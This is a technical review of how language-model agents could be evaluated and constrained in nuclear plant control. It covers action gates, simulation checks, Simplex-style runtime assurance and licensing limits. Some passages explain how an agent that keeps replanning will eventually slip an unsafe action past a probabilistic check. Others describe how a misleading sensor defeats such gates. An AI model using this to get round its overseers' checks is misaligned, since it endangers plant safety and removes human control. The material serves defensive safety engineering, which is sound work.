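| Component | Example of a failure | What the evaluator needs besides the log |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The agent starts feed and bleed while normal cooling still works | The plant conditions that justify each action |
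| Correct target | It opens a valve in the wrong loop | The right equipment for this step and this fault |
| Order | It opens the relief valves before starting the safety pumps | Which actions must come first and which can be swapped |
| Timing | It starts feed and bleed too late | The earliest and latest acceptable times |
| Verification | It starts a pump and never checks the steam-generator level | The readings that confirm success and how soon they should change |
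| Missed required actions | It never trips the reactor | Every action that the procedure requires in these conditions |

Missed actions are the hardest to find because the log contains only what the agent proposed. An evaluator has to work out separately what the agent should have done, then check the log for what is missing. The required actions also change with the state of the plant. For example, a single emergency procedure has 96 paths through it.

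An evaluator can specify the conditions that any acceptable action must meet, and enforce an order only where order affects safety. This avoids the single prescribed sequence that supporters of final-state scoring object to. Experts would still have to write the conditions, and they may disagree about them.

Averaging the results would be a mistake, because an agent that takes 49 correct actions and one that wrongly stops safety injection would still score 98 per cent. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which covers language-model agents in general, offers a better approach. It assesses what an agent achieved, the cost, how well it served and informed the user, whether its actions followed policy, and whether its statements matched the data. It calls a task completed through a serious violation a "corrupt success" and treats it as unacceptable. A nuclear evaluator could likewise specify errors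 that fail a run regardless of its outcome.

Evaluators can also use action-level records to estimate error rates. THERP divides the number of errors of a given type by the number of opportunities to make them, and one run can contain many opportunities. Boring puts typical error probabilities for skilled human actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an agent's rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent opportunities without an error. But actions in the same run are rarely independent. An agent that misjudges the plant at the start may get every later step wrong, so 3,000 actions from 100 runs are weaker evidence than 3,000 independent actions.

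A score based on the procedure also does not account for situations the procedure leaves out. According to the NRC guide, a common feature of serious accidents is that events go beyond what the plans' writers envisaged, so the plans do not fit. An agent could then make the situation worse by following every step, or be right to depart from the procedure. Evaluators would have to judge its actions against the critical safety functions as well as the written steps, which would require operators and engineers who understand the plant.

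## The case for limiting what the agent is able to do

Scores for outcomes or individual actions describe only the tested runs. Many safety engineers doubt that such evidence can ever be enough for a language model, and would rather design its surroundings so that its mistakes cannot do serious harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, think that making an opaque model trustworthy is an intractable problem, because training leaves huge numbers of defects that are each rare. They would treat the model as an untrusted black box, check its output from outside, and arrange the defences so that no single failure causes an accident.

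Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, illustrate the idea with a car. AI can run the adaptive cruise control without being proved safe if a separate collision-avoidance function, which needs only radar and simple rules, can stop the car. A mistake by the AI then makes the drive worse but doesn't cause a crash. They add that researchers showed more than thirty years ago that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for safety-critical software.

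The nuclear industry already relies on successive, independent barriers, a principle it calls defence in depth. Xiao and colleagues argue that an agent with unconstrained authority to act would violate it. Five layers could stand between a language model's proposal and harm to a reactor:

| Layer | What it tests | What makes the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Limited actions | Whether a control bears on a function that has degraded | Fixed formulas |
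| Gates | Whether a step is feasible and safe | Fixed rules, then a language model |
| Prediction | What the plant would do after the action | A simulation or a learned model, usually compared with fixed limits |
| Backup controller | Whether the plant is about to leave the region where the backup can save it | A verified switching rule |
| Protection system | Whether a reading has passed its limit | Fixed set values |

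### Restricting the choice of actions

A large Korean plant of the APR1400 type has more than 80 abnormal operating procedures, and its operators must work out which one applies. *Resilient Autonomous Operation for SMR Abnormal Conditions* (Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes software that skips this diagnosis. It looks for the plant function that has degraded and uses the controls that can restore it, whatever the cause.

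They divided a simulated small reactor into a hierarchy of functions, from the energy balance of the whole plant down to single pumps and valves, and wrote a formula for each function they tested. For the first steam generator, the formula is

|m_FW − m_stm| ≤ ε

where m_FW is the flow of feedwater in, m_stm is the flow of steam out, and ε is a tolerance, which they set at 3 per cent. If the two flows differ by more than that, the function counts as degraded.

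Each function has its own controller, which is a small neural network trained by trial and error, not a language model. A manager network sets targets for the five controllers that move equipment. The controller for the first steam generator can move only two valves. It can open or close each by 2 per cent or leave it alone, which gives nine choices. A single controller for all eight devices in the test would have had 2,916.

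Kim and Kim tried the system on two faults. When a feedwater pump weakened, the responsible controller started another pump, and the flows returned towards normal. When a heat exchanger leaked, a controller opened the bypass valve around it, and the feedwater flow began to stabilise. Kim and Kim describe this as a qualitative proof of concept. Only 6 of 22 planned controllers were active, all in the part of the plant that makes steam.

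The same idea would work with a language model. Ordinary software could calculate which functions have degraded and give the model only the tools relevant to those functions. In a loss of feedwater, the model might be able to operate the auxiliary pumps, the feedwater valves and the relief valves, but it would have no command to withdraw control rods, however badly it reasoned. A list tied to functions could also always include the reactor trip, which would avoid the fault in the procedure graph that blocked a trip at step 1.2.

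This guarantee rules out only actions that are not on the list. A listed action can still be wrong for the plant's current conditions, and Kim and Kim leave filtering out such actions as conditions change to future work. The layer also depends on accurate instruments. Kim and Kim's formula uses the feedwater flow, so a false reading like the one in the NRC's scenario could hide a degraded function or make a healthy one look degraded.

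### Checking each step before it runs

With the agent that Han and colleagues built at KAERI, a valve could fail after the operator approved a plan but before the step that needed the valve. Kim and colleagues, also at KAERI, added two gates that every step must pass before it runs.

The first is a feasibility gate, which reads the plant's current state and rejects a step if, for example, the required valve has failed or stopped communicating. It also checks the agent's own software, including whether the output of one step is in the right format for the next.

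The second gate checks safety in two stages. It first applies fixed rules to check for clear violations, such as a core temperature over its limit or a forbidden withdrawal of control rods. A language model then reviews the whole sequence of actions for risks that are hard to write as numerical rules.

When a step fails, the gate records the reason and passes it to a planner. The planner uses the reason, the current plant data and any relevant passages from the operating manual to replace the failed step or insert new ones before it, and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. If the manual has nothing relevant, a language model writes the new step itself. If the software cannot perform some part of the work, the planner writes instructions for a person. The revised plan then goes through approval and both gates again.

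The evidence for this design is three constructed cases:

- In the first, the equipment worked and the plant was stable, so every step passed.
- In the second, the team set the equipment to be out of order. The feasibility gate stopped the step, and the planner switched to other equipment that could do the same job.
- In the third, the equipment worked but the plant was unstable. The safety gate stopped the step, and the planner added steps to stabilise the plant first and then made the change gradually.

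These cases show that the parts connect as intended. Each gate rejected the one problem the team had prepared for it, but one problem per gate is too few to estimate how often either gate would miss a dangerous step or block a good one.

The two stages of the safety gate offer different guarantees. A fixed rule stops every step that breaks it, as long as the readings are right and the software cannot bypass the rule. It doesn't cover dangers that nobody wrote down. The language model is meant to catch some of those, but its verdict is probabilistic. If it is the same model that wrote the plan, or a closely related one, it may also repeat the planner's mistake. Nuclear engineers know this problem from ordinary software, where the established defence is to use different designs. *GURU* (2026), a design for AI agents in critical engineering work, cites operating experience in which the main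 common-cause concern was a fault present in every identical copy of a program.

Replanning adds another weakness. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a statistical check that wrongly admits an unsafe action with probability α. If an agent tries k different unsafe actions and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

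1 − (1 − α)^k

With α at 5 per cent, this comes to 40 per cent after 10 attempts and 92 per cent after 50. An agent that keeps revising rejected plans will eventually defeat the check, even if nobody intends it to. The formula gives only a rough idea of the danger for the KAERI planner, whose attempts are unlikely to be independent because each responds to the last rejection. A fixed rule that correctly excludes every unsafe action adds no such risk, however often the agent tries.

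### Predicting what an action will do

Rules about single steps cannot easily capture what happens minutes later, so another kind of check first runs the proposed action in a simulation. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for simulated process plants. Conventional software detects the fault, one language-model agent chooses a route back to an acceptable operating state, and another turns the route into commands. The system then runs the commands in a simulation with the same fault. It uses mainly fixed rules to check whether the plant reached the intended state in time, whether it broke any limit or interlock on the way, and whether the commands would move any device too fast.

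If the plan fails, the software reports the failed check to the responsible agent and requests another plan. If no plan passes within a set time, a safety system takes over.

The team tested two small OpenAI models that were already old, GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-4.1-mini. On a rig of four connected tanks with five kinds of fault, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. The published totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60 appear to include ten runs without a fault. On a stirred chemical reactor with three kinds of fault, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23.

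The models differed most when the cooling valve was stuck. GPT-4.1-mini recovered in all 10 runs, usually after about two rejected proposals. GPT-4o-mini recovered in 4, and in most of the others it used up its five extra attempts. Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the fallback had to take over, even though the plant might have kept operating. The figures therefore measure how often the model found an acceptable plan, not how often the plant came to harm. If the check on its proposals is good, a poor model may cause only delay.

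Time is scarce in an upset, though. Runs on the stirred reactor averaged 52 seconds with the newer model, which would have used up nearly all the time available before the automatic trip in the NRC's feedwater scenario. Faster models would help, but the simulation and the checks take time too.

This check guarantees that no plan reaches the plant if it fails in the simulation. Its value depends on how well the simulation matches the real plant, including the fault. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation can test actions only against faults that engineers have already modelled. In the NRC scenario, a simulation with the recirculation valve closed would have shown that starting the last pump would refill the steam generators, so the plan would have passed and the real steam generators would have kept drying out.

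A learned model can replace the physical simulation and give an answer faster. In *AI-Based Framework for Assessing Operator Mitigation Actions During Abnormal Conditions*, Park, Jeon and Na (2025) trained a neural network to predict how an operator's action would affect readings tied to the critical safety functions. Their test fault was a stuck-open spray valve in the pressuriser, the vessel that controls coolant pressure. They simulated 120 cases with different valve openings and delays before an operator closed the valve.

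The water level in the pressuriser stayed fairly stable if the operator acted within 20 seconds of the fault, but became unstable if the operator took more than 30. Pressure required an even earlier response. An action can be soon enough for one safety function and too late for another, so checking a single reading is not enough. The network makes the forecast, and alarm limits help determine whether it is acceptable. The network was trained on only one fault, and its forecasts carry no guarantee in conditions unlike those in its training. The system only gives feedback to operators, and would become a gate only if software blocked actions with a bad forecast.

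An older experiment shows how much depends on the options that such a forecast is used to compare. In *Strategy to coordinate actions through a plant parameter prediction model*, Kim, Bae and Lee (2022) used two learned controllers that shared valves during a simulated reactor startup. One managed pressure and the other water level, and they sometimes gave the same valve opposite commands. Nine prediction models, one for each combination of valve movements, forecast the plant's state up to nine minutes ahead, and software picked the combination with the best score.

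When the software could choose from all nine combinations and scored the average forecast, the water level stayed in its recommended range 94.5 per cent of the time, about the same as with no coordination. When it could choose only between the controllers' own proposals, the level stayed in range 10.7 per cent of the time. A check that can only pick from a poor set of proposals may do worse than no check. A good average can also hide brief excursions. Choosing from all nine combinations kept pressure in the recommended range more often, but pressure entered the range that the team labelled a violation at 406 of 20,000 recorded points, compared with 2 without coordination.

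### Handing over to a simpler controller

The checks described so far examine the agent's proposals. Engineers can also monitor the plant itself and take control away from the agent when the plant gets too close to danger. The standard design, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. It has a complex controller that is not fully verified, a simple, verified backup controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

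*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that prevents F-16 fighters from crashing into the ground. When the predicted recovery path comes too close to the terrain, the system takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Engineers can verify this manoeuvre in advance because it is always the same.

The switching condition needs a few symbols. Let x be the state of the plant and A the set of admissible states, meaning those within every safety limit. Let φ(t; x) be the state that the plant reaches if it starts at x and the backup controls it for a time t. The recoverable states are then

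R = {x : φ(t; x) is in A for every t ≥ 0}

R contains the states from which the backup can keep the plant within its limits from then on. As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains, R is smaller than A because physical systems have inertia and the backup needs time to work. For example, a reactor that has lost all feedwater may still have an undamaged core when it is already too late for feed and bleed. That state would be in A but not in R.

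Engineers next find a function h(x) that is positive only inside R and falls to zero at or before its edge. The command u that reaches the plant is

- u = u_backup if h(x) ≤ ε
- u = u_agent if h(x) > ε

where ε is a positive margin that makes the switch happen before the edge. For a complex plant, h may be too hard to work out in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the present state and check that the plant stays within its limits until it reaches a condition known to be safe. Long forecasts of this kind are more sensitive to noise and to errors in the model.

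The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the agent. If it returns control as soon as h(x) rises above ε, control may switch back and forth between the agent and the backup. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design for vehicles and robots that waits until the backup has stabilised the system. On a reactor, it would probably be wiser to keep the agent disconnected until a person has found out why the switch happened.

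Simplex offers the strongest guarantee of the layers that engineers would have to add. If the plant starts in R, it stays within its limits whatever the agent proposes. Wan and colleagues work out when this still holds for an agent that retries, or even one that is trying to cause harm. The agent must have no other route to the equipment, engineers must have certified the backup, and the gate must admit only actions that are safe in every state the plant could be in, given the readings. If the gate applies that last test with a fixed calculation, then

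P(violation) ≤ Γ + η

Here Γ is the chance that the plant's true state ever falls outside the range estimated from the instruments, and η is the chance that the certified design fails anyway. Neither term refers to the language model, so a plant owner could replace the model without repeating the safety argument. This is attractive when new versions appear every few months.

The term Γ captures the effect of a misleading gauge. Suppose that two plant states produce the same readings, and that an action is safe in one and unsafe in the other. Wan and colleagues prove that the chance of admitting the action when it is unsafe, plus the chance of refusing it when it is safe, must be at least 1. In the NRC scenario, a gate that saw only the pump's flow reading could not tell whether the recirculation valve was open or closed, so it could not reliably decide whether holding off feed and bleed was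 safe. The steam-generator levels would eventually differ between the two states, so the remedy is to have the gate read more instruments rather than to improve its logic.

The guarantee also requires the backup and the monitor to run correctly in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. That protection is lost if a shared operating system crashes and stops the monitor.

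*Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) comes close to applying this pattern to a reactor. A learned controller adjusts the reactor's output to follow demand, and a filter tests each sequence of commands it proposes. The filter rejected sequences from accurate and less accurate versions of the controller at almost the same rate, although the quality of control still depended on the controller. But the filter relies on an accurate simulation, and it cannot guarantee that a safe sequence will still exist at the next step. Following demand is also a normal operating task that a conventional controller can already do.

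Simplex is harder to apply to an upset because it is not obvious what the simple backup would be. In the NRC scenario, the crews had to start feed and bleed themselves. If the existing automation were the only backup, R would exclude the states where intervention is most needed. A plant like the AP1000, which relies less on its operators after an accident, comes much closer to having the backup that Simplex requires.

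The Simplex guarantee does not apply to designs that separate the model from its checker but lack such a backup. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice from language models, disclaims the guarantee for a similar reason, since it evaluates proposals and does not switch controllers in real time. The KAERI gates also lack the guarantee, because they can refuse a step but doing so does not cool the core.

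### The protection system as the last barrier

A reactor's protection system works without any of these additions, whether a person or an agent is controlling the plant. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) uses the protection system to complete a safety argument based on confining the agent. Bye works at the Halden project, an international research programme on people and technology in nuclear plants.

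Bye describes a learned controller that maintained the level in a chemical tank where a conventional controller could not be used. If such a controller has limited inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for that specific job. Nuclear risk analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Bye argues that engineers can answer the first two questions by limiting and testing the controller, and that backup safety systems deal with the third. The claim that the plant is safe may then depend on the traditional systems rather than the AI.

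This argument fits a tank controller better than a language-model agent. Designers can limit the agent's outputs to a short list of commands, but its inputs are much harder to limit. They include procedures, alarms, plant data and perhaps messages from operators, in more combinations than any test programme could cover. Bye also doubts that language models are reliable enough. An AI that is right 94 per cent of the time may suit other work, but nuclear process control needs failure rates thousands of times lower. Bye concludes that AI should not work in the control loop without human oversight.

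Winther and Fredriksen set out what engineers would have to prove. If an independent safety system already exists, they need to show that the AI and its monitor cannot interfere with it. If the ordinary control system is also the safety system, they must show more:

1. The monitor detects trouble and hands over before the plant becomes unsafe.
2. The existing control logic can keep the plant safe once it takes over.
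3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make that logic fail.

A nuclear plant has an independent protection system, so Winther and Fredriksen would treat most of the AI's errors as reliability problems. A bad command might trip the reactor and lose the owner a day's output, but the protection system would prevent an accident.

That is too generous for a reactor, because every trip is a demand on equipment that occasionally fails. Suppose the safety systems fail once in 10,000 demands. An agent that raised demands from one a year to ten would raise the expected frequency of failures from once in 10,000 years to once in 1,000. Engineers would need to show that the protection system works and also limit how often the agent triggers it.

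The independence is also harder to maintain in practice than to show on a diagram. Bye warns of hidden links between systems and of common causes that could disable several at once. For example, an agent and the protection system might depend on the same sensor. If that sensor read too high, the agent could make a bad decision and the protection system could fail to correct it.

The agent's own commands might also contribute to an accident. An agent that could stop safety injection might repeat the operators' mistake at Three Mile Island after the protection system had correctly started it. The simplest defence is not to give the agent that command, but the procedures require safety injection to be stopped under some conditions, so someone else would have to do it.

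## The case for keeping the agent an adviser to licensed operators

Licensed operators already decide when to stop safety injection. On the most cautious view, they should keep making every other decision in an upset too. The agent may explain, warn and recommend, but a crew member decides what to do and, in the strictest version of this view, also works the controls.

Keeping the agent an adviser is attractive because a wrong recommendation does nothing to the plant unless somebody acts on it. In the NRC's feedwater scenario, a model that relied on the misleading flow reading might have advised the crew to wait. The crew could have checked that advice against the falling steam-generator levels, telephoned a colleague to inspect the valves, or ignored the advice. The shift technical advisor is a human precedent for this arrangement.

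### What US law reserves for a person

Section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations sets conditions for every US power reactor's operating licence. A plant's owner may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls, with a few exceptions such as trainees. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the plant is running, and a senior operator must be in the control room. A site with one operating reactor needs at least two of each on every shift.

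An operator's licence belongs to an individual. Under the eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*, it covers one facility and the controls it specifies, and the holder cannot transfer it. An owner therefore could not satisfy the rule by having an operator lend a licence to software.

How much this rules out depends on what counts as "controls". The eCFR defines controls as equipment that, when manipulated, directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity (the balance of the chain reaction). Control rods clearly qualify. A feedwater valve affects power less directly, by changing how much heat the steam generators draw from the coolant. For such equipment, section 50.54 requires only that a licensed operator at the controls know and consent. The relief valves that a crew opens for feed and bleed after the reactor has tripped are harder to classify. The legal distinction depends on an action's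 effect on the chain reaction, which is not always a good guide to the harm a wrong action could do in an upset.

An agent that acts after an operator's approval therefore seems easier to justify legally when it moves a feedwater valve than when it moves a control rod. The approval looks like the consent that the rule requires for the valve, but it is debatable whether the operator or the software has manipulated the control when the agent moves a rod.

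Automatic systems already move control rods at many plants, so the rule cannot forbid all software from doing so. But in their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators distinguish automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, from autonomy, which can respond to situations that nobody programmed it to handle. A language-model agent is autonomous in this sense, so its owner could not assume that the precedent of automatic rod control applies.

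Newer rules loosen these arrangements somewhat. Part 53, an optional licensing route for advanced reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the US industry's trade association. Under the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, only licensed people may still operate the controls. For other equipment that may affect power, however, a licensed person must monitor the plant but need not consent to each action. When a plant varies its output to follow demand, an automated system may be responsible for refusing unsafe requests.

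Part 53 also allows a plant to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency when they conflict with protecting the public, but a licensed person of sufficient rank must approve the departure first. An agent facing an upset that its procedures do not fit would need such a person to approve any departure from the licence conditions.

The NRC would go further in relaxing human control of very small reactors, but only where an accident could do little harm outside the site. Its *Proposed Part 57*, announced in April 2026, would allow designs for remote or autonomous operation and could reduce the role of operators. Few existing plants would come close to qualifying. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, an accident must expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem, roughly three years of natural background radiation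 in the US. The reactor may also contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium, and the core of a large pressurised water reactor holds several times that.

There is pressure for more autonomy, though. Idaho National Laboratory is working with the chipmaker Nvidia on what Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) describes as a first demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI.

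### Safety classes and what they demand of software

Plants classify their equipment by its importance to safety, and the class determines how much evidence the owner must produce. US rules treat equipment as safety-related if the plant relies on it to keep the coolant system intact, shut the reactor down or limit a radioactive release during and after the accidents the plant was designed for. The protection system is in this class. Another, voluntary rule also considers how much each item contributes to the plant's overall risk.

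Section 50.49 requires owners to show that electrical equipment important to safety will work in the heat, pressure, humidity and radiation of the worst accident in which it must operate, even at the end of its installed life. One accepted method is to test an identical item under identical conditions, which works because motors of the same design behave much alike. A language model's response to one upset is far weaker evidence of how it will respond to another.

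For software, the three regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) point to two standards for digital systems that perform safety functions, IEEE 7-4.3.2 and IEC 60880. These standards predate the current interest in AI, so an owner would have to work out which parts apply. The regulators also cite the engineering principle that technology should be as simple as possible for its job, so that engineers can understand how it might fail, and a language model is close to the opposite. They add that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and they agree with Winther and Fredriksen that testing alone is not enough. Where the consequences of failure are very high, they expect AI to be very hard to justify.

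The lack of a failure probability is a particular problem under Part 53. The law firm K&L Gates explains in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) that this rule makes probabilistic risk assessment central to deciding an item's safety class. Such an assessment needs a probability for each failure. Without a defensible figure for the agent, a careful analyst might assume that its output is always wrong and then ask whether the plant is still safe. An adviser could pass that test if the crew can recognise bad advice and manage without it, but an agent that has replaced the crew could pass only if the automatic equipment can handle the upset alone.

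This is probably the best technical argument for an adviser, but it depends on what the crew does with the advice. The regulators suggest asking whether a tool can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether people can verify its output by other means. Their example is an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. Although the turbine is not part of the reactor's safety equipment, less maintenance could cause more turbine trips, which would trip the reactor and place more demands on its safety systems. An adviser that persuaded a crew to postpone feed and bleed could do harm much more directly, even with no access to a valve.

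### What regulators expect of an adviser

CNSC, ONR and NRC chart AI systems by the effect a failure would have on safety or security and by the AI's autonomy, which ranges from informing a person's decision to operating with little or no human involvement. When a failure could be serious, the important difference between the two ends of the autonomy range is whether people can verify the output in a reasonable time before anything acts on it.

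By that standard, an adviser's position on the chart can change during a single upset. In the feedwater scenario, a crew would have had several minutes to check a recommendation about feed and bleed against the steam-generator levels, but less than a minute to check one about tripping the reactor, because the automatic trip was due after 50 to 60 seconds. An operator who follows advice with so little time to check it is relying on the model almost as much as if the model had acted itself.

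The regulators consider a plant whose owner wants AI in the control room to help operators make decisions. No specific standard covers this, so they would expect the owner to collect the existing standards for control rooms, software safety and equipment classes, identify where AI does not fit them, and find ways to manage the remaining risk. One option is to add conventional systems to which the standards fully apply. This is a reasonable way to begin, though the regulators do not estimate how large the gaps would be. Their paper is not formal guidance, and approval in one country would not oblige the others to agree.

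The regulators acknowledge that operators may trust an AI adviser too little or too much. Operators trust their gauges because gauges are reliable, their faults are usually easy to spot, and an operator can memorise the logic circuits behind them. With an opaque AI system, some operators may second-guess every recommendation, while others may assume it is always right, stop checking, and so no longer be an effective backup. The regulators suggest showing the system's uncertainty, adding alarms for doubtful performance, and training staff to recognise its failures and take over. The case for an adviser depends heavily on how often operators catch wrong advice, which needs to be measured in experiments.

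In its September 2025 report *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes regulatory requirements for AI in nuclear work as nascent. It tells developers to ask at the start whether the application needs limits on its use and whether other defences remain if the system fails. The IAEA also warns that more accurate models tend to be harder to explain. This is a problem for an adviser, because an operator needs advice that is right and that someone can check within minutes.

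The IAEA report also describes a trial that ONR and the UK's Environment Agency ran. Participants worked through mock safety cases for two applications of AI. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The resulting recommendations were to introduce AI in phases, pay attention to human factors, and understand the limits of the training data. The agencies' report also called for comparing the benefit of AI with that of existing technology, a step that developers of new tools can easily neglect.

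The Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes another exercise, supported by regulators from several countries. One AI tool that participants considered helps justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. According to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, they insisted on diverse and redundant barriers and suggested tight boundaries to keep the tool within the conditions it was trained on. The exercise also raised concern that people would lose skills. A crew that has relied on an adviser for years may be less able to overrule it in the rare upset where it is wrong.

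### Approving a plan before it runs

Control rooms used advisory software long before language models existed. Computerised operator support systems monitor the plant, assess its condition and help the crew find the right response, as the Farley displays do for the critical safety functions. Texas A&M University's *Bridging AI and nuclear power for enhanced reactor safety* (2026) describes a language-model version, the Advanced Reactor Operation and Monitoring Assistant, which would give operators insights in real time.

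Han and colleagues at KAERI go beyond advice with an agent that carries out a plan once the operator has approved it. They expect that a single team may one day supervise several small reactors, and want software to prepare a response before anyone asks for it.

A detection program checks the plant against fixed limits and alerts the agent if, for example, a control rod falls to 70 steps or lower. The language model then writes a plan in a set format, with a summary of the problem, the proposed actions and the reason for each, a way to verify the result, the risks, and a way to undo the changes. The operator replies in ordinary language, and the model classifies the reply as an approval, a refusal or a question. Another part of the software issues the commands only after an approval.

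In 20 runs, the agent never acted on an alert before the operator approved. This is encouraging, but with so few runs the true violation rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The operator also approved in every run. Han and colleagues report no trials of a refusal, an ambiguous answer or a plan with a deliberate mistake in it, which are the cases where the approval step has to stop the agent from acting.

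Such trials might have exposed weaknesses in the design. Since a language model interprets the operator's reply, it could in principle misclassify a hesitant answer as a yes. A physical button or a fixed confirmation code would easily remove that risk. The approval step also applies only to incidents. When the operator gives the agent a command in normal operation, the plan goes straight to execution, so the operator has agreed to the goal but may not have seen the steps.

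Supervising several reactors would make approval harder. The prototype handles one incident at a time and may delay or miss a second alert while acting on the first. Han and colleagues propose a fleet supervisor that would rank overlapping alerts and hold back each reactor's plan until the crew approves it. A grid failure could upset all the reactors at once, leaving the crew with a queue of plans to read and little time for each. Han and colleagues also foresee fully automatic action in predefined low-risk situations. This would shorten the queue, but it would partly give up the principle that a person decides.

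### Adjusting authority to the operator's workload

Xiao and colleagues' NuHF-Claw system restricts itself to suggestions when the risk of human error is high. It combines two probabilities to estimate that risk while the operator works.

The probability P_t is the chance that the operator runs out of time. Software maps each step of a procedure to the clicks it requires on the control-room screens. A simulated operator, built on a model of human cognition called ACT-R, then works through the clicks and gives a typical time m. Following NRC guidance, Xiao and colleagues assume that real times vary around m according to a lognormal distribution with a shape parameter of 0.28. If the time available is a fixed value t, it follows that

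P_t = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m) / 0.28)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

In the feedwater scenario, P_t depends sharply on the time limit. Suppose crews typically need 12 minutes to begin feed and bleed. P_t is then about 39 per cent with the 13-minute limit that would have applied if they had waited for the automatic trip, but about one in a million with the actual limit of 45 minutes. Nobody should believe a crew is that reliable, which is why the other probability matters.

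That probability, P_c, is the chance that the operator misreads or misjudges something even with enough time. A language model estimates it by rating the conditions that affect human performance, using a method and data from the NRC. The estimate can take up to 150 seconds, but the crews in the NRC's study tripped the reactor in under a minute, so NuHF-Claw could inform only the slower decisions that came later.

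A Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, combines P_t and P_c with the estimated workload to calculate the risk. If the risk is low, the software may help with minor tasks such as finding the right screen. If it is high, the software explains the risk alongside its suggestion and waits for approval.

The system therefore requires human approval when it rates the operator as most likely to make a mistake, and reading the suggestion adds work for someone who may already be overloaded. Letting the software act unsupervised because the operator is struggling would be even harder to defend. It might be better to send the suggestion to another crew member, and Xiao and colleagues plan to extend the system from individuals to teams.

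Xiao and colleagues tested NuHF-Claw by having three graduate students carry out shutdown procedures on a full-scope simulator of a gas-cooled reactor. Each student worked for 20 to 40 minutes, with a reward for speed to create some stress. Software recorded their clicks and cursor movements, and the students rated their own workload on a standard questionnaire. Xiao and colleagues report that NuHF-Claw's predicted times closely matched the recorded ones and that the questionnaires supported its workload estimates. For an upset involving three operator roles, the system gave the busiest role a workload score of about 56 and the others 33 and 37.

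The paper refers to six participants when it discusses these results and does not explain the difference. Whichever number is correct, the experiment measured how well the system predicts an operator's time and workload. According to the abstract, NuHF-Claw also constrains unsafe recommendations, but the results include no case in which it stopped one and no comparison of errors with and without it. The paper lists trials with active control-room crews as future work.

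As a simpler safeguard in the same experiment, the students circled each intended action on a paper card and marked it with a cross once they had done it. Xiao and colleagues report that this effectively eliminated errors of omission. A test with three students cannot show how well the card would work for licensed crews, but researchers who test an AI adviser should compare it with cheap aids like this one, as well as with no aid.

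### Software that checks the operator

In an operation validation system, the operator chooses each action and the software checks it for mistakes. An operator about to stop safety injection might see a warning that coolant pressure does not meet the procedure's condition for stopping it. The forecasting network by Park, Jeon and Na could be used for such checks. So could the code that Park and colleagues use to check an agent's commands against a procedure graph, if it were given an operator's commands instead.

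An agent that checks the crew's plan has an advantage over one that advises first. The crew has to diagnose the upset and form its own plan, which keeps its skills in use and keeps it from starting with the agent's answer. If the agent misses an error, the crew is no worse off than it is today, provided it has not come to rely on the warnings. False alarms are more likely to be a problem, since operators will learn to dismiss an agent that objects too often.

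Under this view, a validator can prompt the operator to confirm an action but cannot block it. If it could block actions, a validator with the faulty rule from the procedure graph, which rejected a reactor trip at step 1.2, would stop a licensed operator from shutting down the reactor. The software would then have the final authority, even with a person still at the controls. A validator that reads the same instruments as the operator will also be misled by the same faulty readings. At Three Mile Island, such a validator might well have confirmed the operators' mistaken belief that the coolant system was full.

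### What plants use now

US nuclear plants have so far used generative AI mainly to work with documents. Diablo Canyon in California was the first to use such tools, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The start-up Atomic Canyon trained its models on the laboratory's supercomputer to speed up searches of a plant's very large stock of records.

In August 2026, Atomic Canyon and several industry groups made a similar product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), available to member plants across the US fleet. One part uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and another deals with operating experience (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*). These tools have no access to the controls. Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, says the purpose is to help workers do more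 and never to replace them (Axios, *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026).

A document assistant is more limited than any of the research systems, and it avoids most, but not all, of the legal and technical problems of an agent that acts. A supervisor who asks it about a procedure during an upset is using it as an adviser, even if no one has assessed it for that role.

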